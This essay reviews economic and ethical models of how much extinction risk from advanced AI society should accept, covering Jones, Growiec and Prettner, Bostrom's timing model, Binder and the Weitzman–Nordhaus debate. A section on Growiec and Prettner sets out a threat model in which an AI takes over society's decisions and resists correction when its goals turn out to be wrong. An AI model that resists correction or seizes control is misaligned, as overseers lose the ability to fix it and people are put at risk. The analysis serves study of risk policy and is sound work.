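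Jones replies that the point doesn't depend on permanent population growth. If the same number of people were born each year and lived twice as long, the population would double and then level off, and a planner who did not discount would accept a risk of up to 50%. This is a fair reply, but it still counts people who don't yet exist. Someone with a person-affecting view would count only the extra years of people already alive.

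### Catastrophes that come later

In Jones's second model, people who survive the adoption of AI are safe from it afterwards. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, allow for disasters that come later. They consider "transformative AI", which can do every economically valuable task better than people can, and divide the path to disaster into four uncertain steps. The AI arrives with probability p₁, and takes over society's main decisions with probability p₂. Its goals conflict with human welfare from the start with probability p₃. If they don't, it may still resist correction when its goals later turn out to be wrong, with probability p₄. The total probability of disaster is

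p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If each step has a 50% chance, the total probability is about 19%. Growiec and Prettner offer such numbers only as illustrations because they know of no expert estimates for the separate steps.

They describe five ways in which an AI in control could destroy humanity. It might not care about people and use the world's resources for something else. It might pursue too narrow an idea of human welfare, leaving out something people need, such as fresh water. Or its idea might be too broad and include something deadly, such as a new addictive drug. Rapid growth might have side effects that build up over decades. Lastly, the AI might stop working after people have come to depend on it.

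Growiec and Prettner also argue that explosive growth requires an AI takeover, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. If so, people can't have the fastest growth without the danger of a takeover. Jones similarly says that the AI most likely to transform living standards is also the most likely to threaten humanity. It would therefore be a mistake to combine one forecaster's prediction of spectacular growth with the low risk estimate of another who expects AI's abilities to stay modest.

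In their main case, growth rises from 1.75% to 30% a year, the discount rate is 3%, and the coefficient of risk aversion is 1.5. They conclude that society should build transformative AI only under these conditions:

- If extinction is certain to follow, it comes no sooner than 196 years after the takeover.
- If the only danger is immediate extinction, its probability is below 0.28%.
- If there is a 0.003% risk of immediate extinction and a further danger that an uncorrectable AI kills everyone after 50 years, the probability of the later disaster is below 1.2%.

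If the yearly risk keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption, they conclude that society should never build it.

These limits are much stricter than Jones's, although a coefficient of 1.5 should make a planner accept more risk than a coefficient of 2 does. Most of the difference comes from the value assigned to a year of life. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to survive, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. With their utility function, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, or over $17 million at $40,000 of consumption a year. In Jones's model, it is worth six years of consumption.

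Changing this value to six, with the rest of their main case unchanged, raises the limit for immediate extinction from 0.28% to about 16%. The earliest acceptable date for certain extinction moves from 196 years after the takeover to about 63. Their scenarios improve on a one-off risk, but 0.28% is not a reliable estimate of how much danger society should accept.

### What is safety worth?

Even if people are going to build advanced AI, they can choose how much to spend on making it safer. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) begins with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP when faced with a mortality risk of about 0.3%. If a statistical life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. Spread over ten years, that is $10,000 a year, or about 12% of GDP per person, which is about $85,000.

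The right budget also depends on how much safety the money buys. In his main case, Jones assumes a 1% risk of extinction in ten years' time. He also assumes that spending can remove at most half of this risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. He calculates that society should spend 15.8% of GDP each year for the ten years, which would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

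Since nobody knows the true values, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, mostly where the risk was very low or the spending did little good. Jones gave no weight to future generations in these results. Adding even one future generation the size of today's population raises the best level of spending in the main case from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP.

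The 15.8% figure does not fit Jones's own value of life. Ten years of such spending would cost each person about $134,000, but reducing the risk by 0.33 percentage points is worth only $33,000 at $10 million per life. Jones appears to have mixed units. He measures spending against ten years of income but values a life at 180 times income, which is right only if "income" means one year's income.

With consistent units and Jones's other assumptions unchanged, society should spend nothing on a 1% risk. Spending becomes worthwhile once the risk passes about 2.4%. At 5%, the median answer in the 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, the best budget is about 8% of GDP a year. A selfish generation could therefore still have good reason to spend heavily on safety, as Jones argues, but only if the risk is higher or the spending more effective than he assumed.

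Shulman and Thornley assume that spending reduces risk much more effectively than Jones assumes. The American programme they propose would cost about $1,200 per person and cut the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. In Jones's main case, the same reduction in extinction risk would cost about $27,000 per person, more than 20 times as much. Some of the gap may be reasonable, since their programme includes familiar measures such as better disease surveillance. But Jones's figure is no better supported by past results than theirs.

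Shulman and Thornley also show that their result does not depend on concern for future generations. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive. Counting only those years lowers the programme's benefit from $646 billion to $517 billion, which is still more than its $400 billion cost. The programme would then break even if it reduced the risk by just under 0.08 points.

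They think this is a better argument to put to a democratic government than one based on the vast number of people who might live later. A government that treated the loss of those people as overwhelmingly bad might cut pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would remove it from office.

Growiec and Prettner get a much larger figure by asking what people would give up to make a future of very fast growth safe. Even with logarithmic utility, they find it worth giving up 87.5% of consumption every year to avoid a 10% risk of immediate extinction. They assume that consumption grows by 30% a year, so people who gave up that much would be back at their original standard of living in about seven years. The figure is therefore of little use for estimating how much people could give up before such growth begins.

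### Why people may spend too little

Leigh gives several reasons why societies spend less on survival than it is worth. Future people can't vote or pay for their own protection. Each country benefits from safety measures that others fund, so each has a reason to let others pay. A company can sell a more capable AI system, but much of the benefit of its safety research goes to rivals and the public. Politicians also get little credit for a disaster that doesn't happen. Leigh concludes that economies invest too much in technologies that create danger and too little in those that protect against it. This suggests that governments should try to influence the kind of innovation that takes place, as well as how fast the economy grows.

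Knowing about the danger could make matters worse. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner argue that people who come to believe extinction is more likely will care less about the future, because they are less sure it will arrive. Someone who expects a 1% chance of extinction every year should give a benefit 50 years away only about 60% of its former weight (0.99⁵⁰).

People who care about their families are less deterred by the risk of their own death than by the risk of extinction. A parent who dies early can still hope that the children will enjoy the benefits of economic growth, but extinction would kill the children too.

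Growiec and Prettner conclude that recognising the risk of extinction can weaken the incentive to prevent it. They make an exception for people who believe that a particular measure will lower the risk, since success would also give them more reason to plan ahead. This exception is large, because most people who pay for prevention expect it to work. In Jones's spending model, a higher risk normally justifies more spending, since there is more danger to remove. The paradox is more convincing for slow investments that do nothing about extinction, such as a sea wall whose benefits will take 50 years to appear.

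### Small risks are a poor guide to large ones

All of Jones's results start from the value of a statistical life, which holds only for small risks. To calculate the cut-offs, he uses this figure to fix the value of life at today's level of consumption and relies on a utility function for everything beyond that, rather than simply multiplying the figure by a large risk.

To see how much depends on the function, suppose an average American can take a one-off risk of death in return for permanently higher consumption, and that consumption would otherwise stay the same. Jones's two main utility functions imply that the person should demand the following:

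| Risk of death | Coefficient of 1 | Coefficient of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.06% more | 0.06% more |
| 1% | 6.2% more | 6.5% more |
| 10% | 1.9 times as much | 3 times as much |
| 20% | 4.5 times as much | No amount is enough |
| One in three | 20 times as much | No amount is enough |

The two functions agree about the small risks that workers take, so a study of wages can't show which is right about a 20% risk. Evidence for the coefficient has to come from other choices, such as how people save and how they react to financial risk. Most estimates are above 1, which favours caution. But Growiec and Prettner warn that a person's wish to smooth consumption over time may have little to do with how much risk of extinction humanity should accept, so they say their own results need "due caution".

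A small change in the coefficient can reverse the decision. In Growiec and Prettner's main case, the highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction is 45% when the coefficient is 1, but about 1 in 87,000 when it is 2. The high value they assign to life exaggerates the difference, but Jones's cut-off for 10% growth also drops from 35% to 4.9% over nearly the same range. With a coefficient of 2, a 5% risk of extinction would be slightly too high to accept for 10% growth but acceptable for infinite consumption. Estimates of the risk are too uncertain for the model to settle a case this close.

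Jones's utility function also gives absurd results for the world's poor. With a coefficient of 2, it falls to zero, the utility of being dead, when consumption is a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year. Billions of people live on less, and the function implies that they would be better off dead, which they clearly do not believe. Jones chose the function to fit average Americans, and it may be a reasonable guide for them, but a planner deciding for all of humanity needs a different one.

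### Losses the planner does not see

Jones admits that his planner treats the death of 10% of the population and a 10% chance of extinction as equally bad. Each person faces the same risk either way, but he notes that many people think extinction is worse, which would justify lower cut-offs.

In his second model, the two are equal partly because of how the population grows. Births and deaths are fixed shares of the population, so a disaster that kills 10% leaves every later generation 10% smaller. The model's population never makes up the loss, whereas the real population did after the Second World War. If the model allowed for such a recovery, the 10% disaster would be less bad than it now implies, but extinction would still be permanent.

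The planner also gives little weight to the distant future. In Jones's main calculations, later years lose about 2% of their weight each year, so everything more than a century away accounts for only about 14% of the total. Discounting at this rate is close to what many people want from a government that acts for its present citizens. Leigh shows how badly discounting can work over longer periods. At a rate of 5%, one person alive today outweighs 8 billion people living 500 years from now. Anyone with an impersonal view will want a much lower rate and, unless AI also lengthens lives, a much lower risk cut-off.

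Permanent disempowerment is even harder to include in these models. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, a 2026 paper, objects that a goal based only on consumption, total utility or survival leaves out much of what would make life good after advanced AI. Like the compensation test, Jones's models overlook the loss of power, so they treat an outcome in which people are rich but powerless as a complete success. Growiec and Prettner include permanent disempowerment in their definition of disaster, but they assign it the same value as extinction in their calculations. Most people would probably rank a comfortable life without power somewhere between extinction and complete success, but no study of wages or savings shows where.

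## Weighing longer lives against the risk that everyone dies

In Jones's models, longer lives justify a much larger risk of extinction than extra wealth does. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) builds a case for going ahead on that benefit. He takes a person-affecting view and asks when superintelligence should arrive if all that matters is how long and how well the people now alive will live. The paper is the strongest recent attempt to show that net-benefit reasoning still works when the possible harm is extinction. Bostrom measures both gains and losses in years of life, so he doesn't have to assign a monetary value to humanity.

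### Risky surgery

Bostrom compares the choice to build advanced AI to that of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a bypass operation. The operation might kill the patient at once. Without it, the patient may live for several more months, with a small but growing risk of a fatal heart attack each day. The patient could also wait for a more skilful surgeon, but might die first. Bostrom thinks this is a better comparison than Russian roulette, which some opponents of advanced AI use, and which anyone can survive by refusing to play.

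In the analogy, the disease is ordinary mortality. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Bostrom expects that a superintelligence with the right goals could cure diseases, reverse ageing, and help prevent wars and pandemics. For the person who dies, a death before these advances arrive is as final as a death caused by AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their 2025 book against building superintelligence *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

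Bostrom is right that there is no safe baseline, and any fair comparison has to count the people who die during a delay. But ordinary deaths, unlike extinction, leave the next generation alive. Extinction also differs from a failed operation, which kills only the patient and which surgeons can learn from before they treat the next one.

### Now or never

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. Without it, people now alive have an average of about 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, Bostrom assumes that everyone's yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that constant rate, people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If p is the probability that the launch kills everyone immediately, launching raises life expectancy when

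(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40, or p < 1 − 40/1,400

The risk cut-off is therefore about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people had 60 years left instead of 40, the cut-off would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. Bostrom also allows for life after the launch being better, not just longer. If each later year is worth twice as much as a year now, the two cut-offs rise to 98.6% and 66.7%.

The cut-off would still be 90% if the figure were 400 years instead of 1,400. It would also stay high if only some people benefited. If a tenth of people got 1,400 years and the rest kept their 40, the average would be 176 years and the cut-off 77%. The result is the same if everyone who survives the launch has a 10% chance of getting the medicine.

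An average can also hide a very unequal result. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader suggests that perhaps only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires would live for 1,400 years. That would raise average life expectancy by less than five hours, so the cut-off for an acceptable risk of everyone dying would be about 0.001%.

### How long is it worth waiting?

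If safety research keeps making AI less dangerous, people can wait for a safer launch, although some of them will die before it. Bostrom's timing model has four inputs:

- **m₀**, the yearly death rate before the launch, which is 1/40, or 2.5%
- **m₁**, the yearly death rate after a successful launch, which is 1/1,400
- **p₀**, the risk that a launch today would kill everyone
- **r**, the rate at which safety work reduces that risk, so that after t years it is p₀e^(−rt)

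If the launch happens after t years, life expectancy today is

(1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

The first part is the years that people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see the launch, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. Life expectancy is highest if people wait until the risk falls to

p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

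and then launch. If the risk is already below p*, they should launch at once.

Suppose the risk today is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, so that r is about 0.105. Then p* is 18.6%, and the risk takes eight months to fall that far. The table gives the best waiting time for other cases:

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk today | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
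| 0.1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 16.9 years |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years where this one has 31.4, but a reader who recalculated it found that to be a misprint.

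Both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch. If a 50% risk falls by 1% a year, waiting a year lowers it by half a percentage point, but 2.5% of people die in that time. If it falls by 90% a year, it drops to 5% after one year and 0.5% after two, so people soon have little reason to keep waiting. The longest waits are justified when progress is fast enough to be worth waiting for but takes many years to make the launch safe.

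Life expectancy changes very little if the launch date moves a few years from the best one. With a 20% risk of extinction that falls by 10% a year, launching today gives a life expectancy of 1,120 years, and waiting the ideal eight months adds less than a year. Waiting five years would lower life expectancy to 1,094 years, a loss of about 2%, but would cut the risk from 20% to 12%. Someone with even a modest concern for humanity's survival might gladly accept that trade.

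The model also greatly overstates how many people die during a short wait. Its death rate of 2.5% a year gives people an average of 40 more years, but in a population of 8 billion it means about 550,000 deaths a day, more than three times the 170,000 that Bostrom cites. The real rate is about 0.8% a year, because most people are still far from old age. At that rate, the best wait in the same example grows from eight months to roughly ten years, even allowing for death rates rising as people age. A 5% risk falling at the same pace would still justify an immediate launch.

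### Discounting and better lives

So far, a year of life in the distant future has counted as much as one lived next year. Bostrom then discounts later years by 3% a year, which makes an average of 40 more years worth about 18 undiscounted years, and an average of 1,400 worth only about 33. In the choice between now and never, this lowers the risk cut-off from 97% to 44%.

Two further changes partly offset each other. Bostrom makes life after the launch twice as good, which raises the cut-off again, and then assumes that extra years add less value the more of them a person already has. For this he uses a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 0.26, applied to years of life instead of consumption. With this coefficient, doubling someone's discounted years raises their value by only about 67%, so the person would refuse a coin toss between doubling them and immediate death. The waiting times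 below assume that the risk falls by 10% a year:

| Model | Cut-off for "now or never" | Wait at 20% risk | Wait at 50% risk | Wait at 80% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| With 3% discounting | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Also twice as good a life | 72% | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Also diminishing value of extra years | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

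Discounting usually favours a later launch, because it shrinks the value of the distant centuries that people would be risking their present lives for. It can favour an earlier launch if life afterwards would be much better, since an impatient person wants the better life soon. With a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the wait from 10.4 to 12.5 years if life after the launch would be no better. If life would be twice as good, the same change shortens the wait from 7.7 to 5.7 years.

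Even an infinitely good future wouldn't always justify an immediate launch. With a 3% annual discount rate and a risk of everyone dying that falls by 10% a year, people should wait if that risk is above 34%, because safety work raises their chance of reaching that future faster than death and discounting reduce its value.

The risk that remains at the best launch date can be very high. In the full model (last row), if a 50% risk falls by only 1% a year, the best time to launch is after 4.4 years, when there is still a 48% chance that everyone dies. Bostrom takes the coefficient of 0.26 from health economics research on how people value length of life. Nobody has ever had to choose between lifespans of centuries, so this coefficient is at least as uncertain here as Jones's are for very large changes in wealth.

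### A short pause before deployment

Safety research may not progress at a steady rate. Bostrom expects it to speed up once developers have a system capable enough to launch, because they can then test that system and use it in the research, and to slow later as the easiest problems run out. In his example scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after such a system exists, then 25% a year for one year, 5% or 10% a year for the next five years, and 2% a year after that.

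Under these assumptions, the best plan is often to build the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before using it widely. If the system existed today and carried a 20% risk, the ideal pause would be 1.3 years, which would cut the risk to about 10%. If the risk started at 50%, the ideal pause in one scenario would also be 1.3 years, and people would launch with a 26% chance of extinction remaining. Rapid progress would be over by then, and in Bostrom's model the harm from waiting longer would outweigh the benefit.

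Bostrom calls this strategy "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some scenarios it favours reaching the dangerous stage sooner than developers otherwise would, so that rapid safety progress can begin. If such a system were five years away, its risk were 20%, and safety work cut that risk by 10% a year until it was built, the ideal plan would be to build it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years.

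The lengths of these pauses depend largely on the assumptions about when progress slows. Of the 56 combinations of scenario and starting risk that Bostrom reports, 44 call for a pause. In 32 of those, the pause ends exactly when one of the assumed periods does, after 0.3, 1.3 or 6.3 years. Pausing while research is most productive is a sensible idea, but these results are weak evidence that the right pause would be about a year. Bostrom also considers tests that reveal how dangerous a system is. If such tests are available, people should use the results to decide when to launch.

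An actual pause could also go wrong. It might come too early, so that people lose patience before the dangerous stage. It might drive the work into secret military projects. Chips and algorithms might keep improving in the meantime and make progress explosive when the pause ends. A temporary ban might become permanent, and enforcing it worldwide might require an oppressive government. Bostrom is most comfortable with a leading company using up its head start on safety work, because that pause ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he notes that the leading companies are only a few months apart, so this pause would be short.

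Some of these objections apply only to a badly designed pause. One reader replies that a serious pause would also cover chips and algorithms, and that instead of having a fixed end date, it would be lifted when countries agreed it was safe. That would deal with the problem of a sudden surge, but it would make a permanent ban more likely.

### Who should be in a hurry?

People with less time left have more reason to hurry. Suppose the risk is 50% today and falls by 10% a year. In Bostrom's basic timing model, someone who expects to live another 10 years should want to launch after about four months, while someone who expects to live another 60 should want to wait almost 13 years. People who are poor or in constant pain also have less to lose and more to gain.

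Bostrom adds that many ethical theories give extra weight to the interests of the worst off. The worst off include the old and the sick, so this would favour an earlier launch. One could object that a person who has lived 70 years has already had a full life, so society should protect the young first. Bostrom replies that people may tire of life in old age because of illness and loneliness, which the new medicine might remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that many old people value the time they have left, but not that they would risk their grandchildren's lives to get more.

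Bostrom considers love between generations and thinks its effects may roughly cancel out. A grandparent might want to wait for a grandchild's sake, but a young person might want to hurry for the sake of a dying parent.

### Consent and what people want

The patient in Bostrom's surgery analogy can refuse the operation. Häggström, a mathematician who has long written about the dangers of AI, objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent, although it discusses an operation on everyone. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks for consent from a solid majority of the world's population.

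Even if a majority favored launching superintelligence early, doing so could put an unwilling minority at risk of death. A long delay has a similar problem, since some of the people who would die during it might have preferred an early launch. Whether the two are equally bad depends on whether delaying a cure harms people or merely fails to help them. Readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* disagreed. One argued that you can sue a factory whose pollution gave you cancer, but not a scientist who retired a year before they would have found the cure. Another replied that holding a gun to a surgeon's head to stop an operation certainly harms the patient.

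An enforced pause is more like stopping the surgeon than like retiring early. But most people would let the authorities stop a surgeon whose operation might kill everyone in the hospital. Drug regulators also make patients wait for trials, although some die while waiting. So deaths during a delay count against it, but they don't give anyone the right to impose the risk of extinction on others.

Bostrom answers that a patient makes the final decision but can still benefit from an analysis of the options. This is a reasonable defence of writing the paper, but it leaves open who should decide about superintelligence. Bostrom doubts that the process for making that decision will be ideal or fully legitimate.

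Häggström also doubts that people want the trade-off the model supports. He expects that the average person, if asked what risk of an AI catastrophe in 2030 would be worth taking to live to 1,000, would react with disbelief at the question rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. This is only a guess about public opinion, but a plausible one.

Jan Kulveit, one of the researchers behind *Gradual Disempowerment*, raises a related objection in the online discussion, that people want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom agrees that many people have such wishes, but says that the wish for the world not to end belongs in a separate analysis, which he has not yet written. But people alive today have this wish, so even a person-affecting view should count it if it gives weight to what people want as well as to how long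 they live. The model doesn't count it, so it is narrower than its subtitle, *Mundane Considerations for Existing People*, suggests.

### A gamble that would probably kill everyone

In the simplest model, a 96% chance of killing everyone is acceptable because the remaining 4% would bring such long lives. Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk can also be read as the share of the population expected to die. One reader asks about a plan that kills 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. In this model, as in Jones's, the plan scores the same as a 97% chance that everyone dies, yet almost anyone would call it monstrous. The reader adds that the gamble is even worse in one way, because it would probably leave no survivors.

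Bostrom replies, in the same discussion, that calling 97% "acceptable" would be highly misleading, because the figure shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy in a model that ignores many other considerations. He adds that deliberately killing people chosen by lottery may be worse than letting a technology advance, even if the expected deaths are equal, and that the lottery would treat people very unequally in the end.

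These are good reasons to treat the two cases differently, but they don't make the original gamble attractive. The problem remains in the more complicated models, including one in which the best choice is to launch at a 48% risk. The same reader calculates that if a 50% risk falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch under the basic timing model is when the risk reaches 32%. Waiting a few more decades would make the risk very small, but many people now alive would die before the launch.

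The models also leave out fates other than early death or a long, good life. Bostrom notes that an AI with the wrong goals might not kill everyone, and concludes that the tolerable probability of building one could be higher than the cut-off for extinction, perhaps as high as 100%. This holds only if the survivors' lives would still be worth living, because his formula gives every year after the launch a positive value. Another reader worries that people might live in servitude to whoever controls the AI. If permanent disempowerment meant centuries of misery, longer lives would make the outcome worse.

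### Other routes to longer lives

Comparing launching superintelligence only with never launching it ignores the possibility that people could get the same medicine another way. Several readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* suggest research on ageing, more limited AI tools for biology, or preserving the dead until medicine improves. If people have a chance s of reaching a 1,400-year life expectancy without superintelligence, the cut-off risk for launching falls from 97% to (1 − s) × 97%. A 10% chance lowers it to 87%, and a 50% chance to 49%.

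Bostrom accepts that a medical breakthrough would justify a much longer wait, even before it took effect, because people would expect to live long enough to see a safer launch. He tests a case in which the death rate falls to 1 in 1,400 a year as soon as a launchable system exists. If that system exists today and carries a 50% risk, the ideal pause grows from 1.3 to 6.3 years with 3% discounting, or to about 15 years with 1.5%. If the death rate doubled instead, for example because early AI helped people make weapons, the ideal pause at a 20% risk would shrink from 1.3 years to under seven months.

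Critics say that Bostrom never estimates how likely a medical breakthrough is, although he models safety progress in great detail. He replies that research on ageing has progressed slowly so far and that very few people have chosen to have their bodies preserved. He thinks AI short of superintelligence might speed up medical research, which he sees as another reason to pause late. It is also a reason to direct more AI research towards medicine, because if people lived longer, fewer would die while waiting for a safer launch.

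### When future generations count

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom took an impersonal view and reached a very different conclusion, that even a very long delay in technological progress can be worthwhile if it lowers existential risk. If civilisation could last for a billion years, a delay of 10 million years would use up only 1% of that time, so a reduction in risk of just over one percentage point would justify it. On this view, a few decades of delay hardly matter unless waiting brings dangers of its own.

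Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, considers those dangers. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a common name for AI as broadly capable as people. While humanity waits, it faces a yearly background risk of extinction from other causes, such as engineered diseases, and superintelligence might protect against them. In Binder's model, people should wait as long as safety work raises the chance of a successful launch by a larger percentage each year than the background risk takes off humanity's chance of surviving. If the background risk is h a year and the risk from AI shrinks at rate r, the best time to launch is when the risk from AI reaches

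h/(h + r)

This is almost the same as the formula for p* in Bostrom's timing model. The main difference is that Binder counts the risk of humanity dying out during the wait, while Bostrom counts each person's much larger risk of dying. If the background risk is 0.1% a year and a 20% risk from AI falls by a tenth each year, humanity should wait about 29 years, until the risk from AI is just under 1%. Under Bostrom's model, it should wait eight months. Most of the urgency in his results therefore comes from the person-affecting view.

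People can want a longer wait without adopting a fully impersonal view. A reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* supposed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. In the same example, this lengthens the wait from eight months to 11 years and cuts the risk at launch from about 19% to 6%. The 10% is about 112 years per person, which is a lot to ask, but people would still expect to live more than 1,000 years.

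Bostrom defends his choice of a person-affecting view by saying that it may be one part of a more plausible ethics. He doesn't claim that the view is correct, and he says that his analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself. Häggström thinks this lets Bostrom make a case for haste without taking responsibility for it, especially as he has left the impersonal analysis for later. The criticism is partly fair, because Bostrom states some conclusions without qualification, such as the claim that surgery is the right analogy, and readers could easily take them as his overall judgment. But governments and voters give much more weight to people alive today than to distant generations, so it is useful to know what a view close to theirs implies.

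Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish actors who care about their own survival should be willing to accept higher risks than that. Spreading AI safety techniques therefore might not always reduce existential risk. For example, a developer might hold back a system with a 40% risk but launch it once a new technique had cut the risk to 15%, even though waiting longer would have been much better for humanity.

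## Tiny, disputed and repeated probabilities of total loss

The developer in Binder's example knows that its system carries a 40% risk, but real developers have no such figure. Jones, Bostrom and Binder all take the probability of extinction as given, and critics of expected value attack this part of the calculation most often.

### When the expected loss has no limit

The economist Martin Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, asked what we can learn from cost–benefit analysis about a catastrophe whose probability nobody can determine. His main example was climate change, though he listed "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen possibly comparable dangers. He proved a "dismal theorem", which states that under certain conditions the expected loss has no upper limit, so people should give up almost everything they have to avoid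 it.

A simple sum shows how this can happen. Suppose that utility is −1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's level. (This is the usual formula when the coefficient of relative risk aversion is 2.) Utility is −1 today, −2 if consumption halves, −4 if it halves again, and so on without limit. Now suppose there is a 5% chance of a disaster that halves consumption once, a 2.5% chance of one that halves it twice, a 1.25% chance of three halvings, and so on. The chance of any disaster at all is only 10%, but together the disasters contribute

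5% × (−2) + 2.5% × (−4) + 1.25% × (−8) + … = −0.1 − 0.1 − 0.1 − …

to expected utility, and this sum never stops growing. Each disaster is half as likely as the one before but twice as bad. If each were only a third as likely as the one before, the terms would shrink and add up to −0.3.

A distribution has a fat tail when the probability of extreme outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially. Weitzman argued that ignorance alone can produce one. Suppose the logarithm of future consumption follows a bell curve. If people knew the curve's width, they could treat extreme disasters as vanishingly rare. But they have to estimate the width from a limited number of observations, so they must allow for the chance that it is much greater than it looks. Averaging over all the possible widths gives Student's t-distribution, whose tails shrink only as a power of the distance from the centre. As the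 logarithm of consumption falls, the value of an extra unit of consumption grows exponentially. That value eventually grows faster than the probability shrinks, however many observations people have.

Weitzman's formal result concerns how much people would give up today for one more certain unit of consumption in the future. If C is future consumption, η the coefficient of relative risk aversion and β the discount factor, this amount is the expected value of βC^(−η). He sets a floor, D, on how low consumption can fall, and proves that

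E[βC^(−η)] → ∞ as D → 0

### Does a finite value solve the problem?

William Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that the theorem needs very strong assumptions. A fat tail can still give a finite total, as the version with thirds in the sum above does. The theorem also needs utility to fall without limit as consumption approaches zero, which Nordhaus found unrealistic. With such a utility function, society should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10²⁰, or far smaller. If the worst outcome has a very large but finite value, the result is no longer infinite.

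Nordhaus added that the theorem does not include policies. If nothing could prevent the worst outcomes, they should have no effect on the decision, however bad they are. He also looked at falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. The worst falls were rare enough that, in his simplified version of the theorem, the expected value would become infinite only with a coefficient of at least 4, which is higher than most estimates. This is weak evidence about extinction, because every country in the data had the rest of the world to trade with and to help it recover.

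In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), a response to an earlier version of these objections, Weitzman agreed that anyone can remove the infinity. His point was that the answer then depends on how they remove it. His own example shows this well. With a coefficient of 2 and a floor on consumption, his utility function has the same form as Jones's 7 − 1/c, but with a much larger number in place of the 7. The table shows what share of consumption people should give up to remove a 0.5% risk of total catastrophe:

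| Value of survival, as a multiple of consumption | Share of consumption worth giving up |
|---|---|
| 6 (Jones) | 3% |
| 100 (Weitzman's rough figure for one person's life) | 33% |
| 1,000 (Weitzman's illustration for civilisation) | 83% |

Nordhaus is right that a finite value removes the infinity, but as Weitzman argues, this settles much less than it seems to, because nobody has a good way to choose between 100 and 1,000.

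An infinite expected loss would be useless for deciding about AI, because launching a superintelligence and never launching one both leave some chance of extinction, so both would have an expected value of minus infinity. Extinction also fits the theorem poorly. For people alive today, it is one definite outcome rather than a series of ever-larger losses, and its probability multiplied by the loss is finite if the loss is finite. On an impersonal view, the loss may again be unbounded, since the number of future people who might never live has no obvious upper limit.

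### Tiny chances of enormous stakes

The 17th-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should bet on God's existence because any chance of an infinite reward outweighs a finite loss. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) reaches a similarly strange result using only finite numbers. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet in return for a magical reward the next day. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has such powers and will keep his promise at 1 in 10 quadrillion, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal hands over the wallet because the expected gain is 100 happy days and the wallet is worth only one.

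Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, considers a new AI model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. That amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. Including Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future people raises the figure to 10 billion. With Bostrom's largest estimates of the future population, even a 1 in 10³⁰ chance would mean trillions of expected deaths. Häggström thinks crossing a street has a greater chance than 1 in 10³⁰ of setting off a global catastrophe, so anyone who took these sums literally could never leave the house. He takes the figure of 8,000 seriously but won't declare the risk forbidden on that basis alone.

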